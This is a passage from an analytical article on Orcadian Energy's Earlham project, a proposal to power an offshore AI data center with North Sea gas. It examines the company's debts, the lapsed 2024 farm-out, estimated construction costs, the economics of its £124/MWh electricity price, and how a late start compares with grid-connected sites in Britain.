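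The long wait explains why the agreement ended better than it explains why the partner signed it, and Orcadian reported no regulatory setback in September that would have lengthened the wait. But no date for first power had been published, so the partner may have seen a detailed schedule only after it signed. If it had hoped for electricity before 2030, it would have had little reason to use the rest of the 90 days.

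## Who would pay, and what a late start costs

Orcadian had £319,903 in the bank at the end of 2025. The Earlham project would probably cost £7 billion to £14 billion, about half of it for computers, so almost all the money would have to come from other companies. Those companies would get no income from the project until the 2030s. Whether cheap electricity could make up for the wait depends on how much they could earn elsewhere in the meantime.

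### Orcadian's finances

At 31 December 2025, Orcadian owed about £3.9 million due within a year and had only about £0.5 million in current assets, including cash, according to its half-year results, published in March. It had lost about £0.5 million in the six months to that date. Nearly all its other assets, £4.7 million on paper, were past spending on oil and gas exploration, which it could not use to pay its bills.

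Despite its loss, Orcadian used only £86,000 in cash on its operations over the six months, because the amount it owed to suppliers and others grew by nearly £400,000. The directors judged that the company had enough resources to continue, but this seems to depend on creditors being willing to wait.

Orcadian's largest lender is Independent Power Corporation (IPC), a British developer of power stations. According to Orcadian, IPC agreed in July 2026 to wait until 31 December 2027 for repayment of about £1.34 million, at a fixed interest rate of 8.5%. If Orcadian pays nothing before then, the debt will grow to about £1.5 million. Even in the best case, Earlham would only just have its Letter of No Objection by that date. The extension doesn't cover Orcadian's other debts, and in December its unpaid bills and accrued costs alone came to £2.7 million, more than five times its current assets.

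Orcadian has covered its running costs partly with £500,000 of convertible loan notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. energy-pedia's *Orcadian Energy announces results for the year ended 30 June 2025* (2025) describes this money as working capital. The notes pay 10% interest, convert at 13.5p a share and fall due on 31 January 2028. By September 2026 Orcadian had received the full amount, and lenders had converted all but £337,500 of it, according to Orcadian Energy's *CLN completion*. Converting the rest would increase the number of shares by only about 3%. If the lenders prefer cash, Orcadian will have to repay them a month after IPC's deadline.

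Orcadian has also proposed selling royalties, which are shares of future revenue, to Albion Labs Canada. Albion would turn them into digital tokens to sell to its own investors. Orcadian expects to offer up to 5% of revenue from particular projects, but neither company has to go ahead and there is no minimum sum, according to energy-pedia's *Orcadian Energy announces potential funding structure with Albion Labs* (2026). A royalty is taken from revenue before costs are deducted, so selling one on Earlham would make the project slightly less attractive to whoever paid to build it.

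These are the latest accounts available. According to Investegate's list, Orcadian had not published its results for the year to June 2026 by 24 November. They were not late, since it published the previous year's on 31 December.

### What happened to the 2024 farm-out

Orcadian had already spent two years trying to get another company to pay for Earlham. In 2024, when it was behind on a loan from Shell, a potential partner paid $100,000 directly to Shell, according to Orcadian Energy's *Earlham Exclusivity and Shell Facility Agreement* (2024). In return, the partner got security over the Earlham license and exclusive rights to the project until the end of September 2024, extendable to December if it supplied the rest of the money. Two years later, the US developer paid nothing for its option.

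In December 2024 Orcadian announced the farm-out, the sale of half of Earlham and Orwell to The Marine Low Carbon Power Company (MLCP). MLCP belongs to an IPC subsidiary and Richmond Offshore Energy. IPC took over the Shell loan as part of the same arrangements.

Orcadian Energy's terms set a price of $2.2 million. MLCP would have paid $1.4 million of it on completion by canceling debt that Orcadian owed to the IPC group, rather than in cash. The other $800,000 would have come in two installments after production started, and only if the field delivered more than 50 million cubic feet a day of gas fit for the turbines.

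Orcadian would have gained more from the "carry". MLCP would have paid Orcadian's half of the development costs until first gas, then taken 80% of the revenue instead of 50% until it had recovered those costs. Orcadian could have kept half of the field without raising any money for construction.

The terms were non-binding, and the companies did not complete the sale in early 2025 as they had hoped. In November 2025 Orcadian Energy's *IPC presents at ADIPEC* (2025) still called IPC "our partner" and said the two intended to develop Earlham together. In March 2026 Orcadian was still discussing "a potential farm-out", while MLCP and IPC looked for money to build the power station. By July Orcadian was leading the project with 100% of the license. Its announcement mentioned IPC only as a lender and did not mention MLCP.

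Orcadian does not appear to have announced the end of the farm-out, as Investegate's list has no title about its completion or cancellation. But the sale cannot have gone through as planned, because Orcadian kept the whole license and still owed IPC the debt that the sale was supposed to cancel. The most likely explanation is that MLCP and IPC could not finance the power station, which Orcadian had called the key to moving Earlham forward. Some cooperation may have survived, because the July announcement's picture of the platforms is credited as the copyright of Richmond Offshore Ltd, whose name is very close to that of MLCP's other owner.

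IPC also still has a claim on the project, because its loan is secured against license P2680, or will be once the companies complete the paperwork. A new partner would probably want Orcadian to repay IPC, or IPC to give up its claim, before spending much on the gas. Orcadian doesn't have the £1.34 million it would need to repay the loan, though that would be a trivial amount for a hyperscaler.

### What the project would cost

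Orcadian has not published a construction cost. The figures below are rough estimates for a first phase with 200 MW of IT load. They are based on typical costs in 2025 and 2026, plus an allowance for building at sea.

| Part | Estimated cost | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Wells and wellhead platform | £0.2–0.5 billion | Three wells at Earlham, new wells at Orwell and a pipeline between them |
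| Power station | £1–2.5 billion | 300 to 400 MW of turbines, carbon capture, compressors and a platform |
| Data hall | £2–4 billion | A platform, cooling, power equipment, batteries and fiber cables |
| Computers | £4–7 billion | Processors, storage and the network between them |
| Total | £7–14 billion | |

The wells are the easiest part to estimate because companies have drilled many in the area, usually for tens of millions of pounds each. The power station is much harder to estimate because no one has a price for putting such a plant on a platform. On land, turbines might cost £1,500 to £2,000 per kilowatt in the current market, and carbon capture roughly doubles that. The estimate for the data hall starts from about £8 million to £11 million per megawatt on land, and its upper end allows for an offshore hall that costs nearly twice as much.

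A deal of the same size as Earlham gives a guide to what the computers would cost. In November 2025 the data center company IREN agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing from 200 MW of IT load in Texas, and to buy the computers and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion (about £4.4 billion at $1.33 to the pound). The Memphis data center that Orcadian Energy used for comparison should hold 220,000 processors in 400 MW, so Earlham, at 200 MW, might hold 110,000. At the IREN price, each processor would cost about £40,000, including its share of the other equipment, though newer models may well cost more.

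Announced totals for British data centers on land are lower for their size. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) puts the Loughton project, which Microsoft left in October, at £2 billion. The project needs 90 MW, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026), so it would cost about £22 million per megawatt. The developer of a 1 GW data center in Norfolk expects £25 billion of investment, including a large solar farm, according to The News International's *1.3GW solar farm, 1GW data centre planned near King's Lynn*. At that rate, 200 MW would cost £5 billion. Developers often leave some or all of the computers out of such figures, so they are hard to compare with the £7 billion to £14 billion for Earlham.

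Orcadian Energy says it had 80.3 million shares in July, which were worth £10 million at 12.5p each. The project would cost 700 to 1,400 times as much, and the wells and their platform alone would cost at least 20 times as much.

This spending would come in stages. The Concept Select Report might cost a few million pounds. Detailed design, environmental surveys and work on the old wells would probably cost tens of millions more before the regulators gave consent. Construction would cost billions, and the computers would come last. A partner would therefore put in its first money when the project is most likely to fail and the money is hardest to recover.

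### How Earlham Gigagrid Ltd is meant to raise money

Orcadian could try to pay for the early work by selling new shares. To raise £10 million at 12.5p a share, it would have to double the number of shares. Existing shareholders would then own half as much of the company's assets, including the oil at Pilot.

Outside investors could buy shares in Earlham Gigagrid Ltd, whose subsidiary would own license P2680. Orcadian's stake in the license would shrink as those investors put money in, but its shareholders would keep the same interest in its oil projects and Central North Sea gas prospects, according to the July announcement that energy-pedia reprinted.

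But it would not protect Orcadian's share of Earlham. If investors valued Gigagrid at £10 million and put in £40 million for design and approvals, Orcadian would be left with 20% before anyone had raised money for construction. Orcadian might do better to negotiate a carry like the one in the 2024 farm-out, or a small royalty on the gas.

The July plan would transfer the whole license to Gigagrid, including the Clover prospect. The 2024 farm-out covered only the part of the license containing Earlham and Orwell, which apparently left Clover with Orcadian. New investors in Gigagrid would therefore also own part of a prospect that the data center may never need. By late November, none of the titles on Investegate's list mentioned an outside investor in Gigagrid.

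### Is £124 a realistic price?

Orcadian's main offer to a data center company is electricity at about £124 per megawatt-hour. Orcadian says this price would give a return of 20% on the gas development and 15% on the power station. It compares the price with a government figure of £218 for the largest industrial users of British grid electricity in 2026. The £124 estimate is unverified and depends on the gas price, the construction cost and how much the station runs.

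The calculation also assumes that the project will operate for twenty years. Running the first phase for that long would take 320 to 450 bcf of gas. Orcadian has 145 bcf, and success at Clover would raise that to only about 300 bcf. Orcadian may expect to find more gas nearby or to move the station to another field, but it did not say so.

If the gas lasts eight years instead of twenty, investors have to recover their money much faster. At a 15% return, each £1 billion of construction cost adds about £80 to the price of a MWh over twenty years and about £110 over eight. Tax, running costs and the years of construction would raise the price further. At £124 per MWh, the wells and power station could cost at most £1.6 billion to build if the gas lasts twenty years, or £1.1 billion if it lasts eight, even if they cost nothing to run. The estimates above range from £1.2 billion to £3 billion.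 If Orcadian has the construction cost right but the gas lasts eight years, the price might rise to as much as £170.

Carbon charges could push it higher. Orcadian assumed the station would pay them only on the 5% of carbon dioxide it failed to capture, and that its customer would not pay the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy. Under the UK Emissions Trading Scheme, a power station can normally deduct captured carbon dioxide only if it goes to a permitted storage site. Without the deduction, a carbon price of £60 a tonne would add more than £50 to each MWh, because Earlham's gas contains so much carbon dioxide. Earlham might therefore need a storage permit to be profitable, even if the plan to recover more gas did not legally require one.

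Orcadian's estimate of the cost of capture also looks low. The company puts the extra cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide at about £11 a tonne, or roughly £150 million for the 14 million tonnes it would capture at Earlham. At the onshore prices above, the capture plant alone would cost over £400 million, not including the cost of putting it on a platform. Orcadian argues that it would save money by designing the capture plant in from the start, needing no long pipeline and using the extra electricity from Capsol's process. These are sensible reasons to expect a lower cost, but the savings would have to be very large.

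### What a year's delay costs

Even at £124, electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI computing. The table uses the IREN deal, under which Microsoft is to pay about $9.7 billion over an average of five years for computing from 200 MW of IT load. The table also assumes the computers last five years and the whole data center draws a constant 230 MW, or 2 TWh a year.

| Yearly amount | Earlham at £124/MWh | British grid at £218/MWh |
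|---|---|---|
| Income from computing | £1,460 million | £1,460 million |
| Cost of computers | £870 million | £870 million |
| Cost of electricity | £250 million | £440 million |
| Margin before the hall, staff and interest | £340 million | £150 million |

Earlham would save its customer £190 million a year. But if the customer could start a year sooner at another site, it would have to weigh that saving against the year's margin it would lose by waiting.

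A sensible owner would avoid leaving computers idle during the wait by ordering them when the hall was nearly ready, and by then the same money would buy faster processors. This makes a planned delay much cheaper than an unexpected one. If the owner had already bought the computers, a year without power would waste £870 million worth of their short working life, over three times Earlham's yearly electricity bill. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings.

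The partner in the September agreement would have had a strong reason to leave if it had already ordered computers or promised computing to a customer by a certain date. It has not disclosed whether it had done either.

A late power station or capture plant could also leave the hall empty. Investors who want a 15% return on a £3 billion hall lose £450 million for each year it earns nothing.

#### When early power is worth more than cheap power

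Suppose a company can choose between a grid site that is ready sooner and Earlham, which has cheaper electricity for eight years. Suppose also that both sites close when Earlham's gas runs out, and that the company discounts future money at 15% a year. The table shows the yearly margin the grid site must exceed for the earlier start to be the better choice.

| Grid site's head start | Earlham charges £124 | Earlham charges £170 |
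|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £850 million | £430 million |
| 2 years | £400 million | £200 million |
| 4 years | £170 million | £90 million |
| 6 years | £100 million | £50 million |

With the £150 million margin from the IREN example, the grid site beats Earlham if it is ready about four and a half years earlier. If Earlham's electricity costs £170, a head start of less than three years is enough. Earlham could therefore compete with a British site that had to wait until around 2030, provided Earlham met its best-case date of 2032 and its target price.

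A company that needs computers for its own AI services may value them at far more than their rental price, especially if it is turning customers away. If it could make £850 million a year from the computers, starting one year sooner would be worth more than eight years of Earlham's cheaper electricity.

A company that only rents out computers has less to gain from starting early in Britain. At the grid price, its £150 million margin would probably not cover the building and staff, so it would be more likely to build in a country with cheaper electricity. Industrial users in the United States pay roughly £70/MWh on average, which would cut the yearly electricity bill to £140 million and raise the margin to £450 million. For an American developer with a choice of sites at home, Earlham would start later and cost more.

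### The case for paying a premium

Orcadian's directors cite a competitive price without subsidy. They also cite research by the consultancy Thunder Said Energy, which found that US buyers have paid well above development cost for data center sites that already have power and permits.

Orcadian warns that the research covers only land in the US and "cannot be applied directly" to an offshore development in Britain, according to the announcement that energy-pedia reprinted. Orcadian also says the research is not a valuation of Earlham or Gigagrid. Those buyers paid for sites where they could start building at once, while Earlham has neither power nor permits.

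Orrön Energy, a Swedish company, is closer to having something of that kind to sell. It has secured British grid connections for 1.1 GW of data centers on three sites and plans to sell them before the expensive construction begins, according to New Project Media's *Orrön Energy mulls behind-the-metre solutions*. Orrön expects a better price if it can also offer temporary power until the grid connections are ready. Orcadian also wants another company to pay for construction, but its buyer would have to obtain the approvals too.

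The shortage behind these premiums exists in Britain. In July 2026 Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported that requests to connect large electricity users had risen from 41 GW to 125 GW in less than a year, with data centers accounting for at least 80 GW. Many of these projects are speculative, and Ofgem has proposed a fee and progress deadlines to remove the weaker ones. If it succeeds, serious developers on land could get power sooner, and Earlham's independence from the grid would be worth less.

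The government is also trying to shorten the wait for a grid connection. Legal 500 reports that under the Data Centre Covenant, published on 28 October, data centers the government considers strategic could move up the queue if they meet tests on energy costs, the environment, jobs and security. In exceptional cases, the government may help them use temporary generators on site. Earlham does not need a grid connection, so the covenant's main benefit would go to its competitors.

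Teesworks, a competing site in northeast England that was once used for steelmaking, already has almost as much electricity available as Earlham's first phase would need. It has 200 megavolt-amperes, enough for a data center drawing up to 200 MW in total, according to ITPro's *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans*. A new substation with seven times that capacity is due by the end of 2029, more than two years before Earlham could produce its first power at the earliest.
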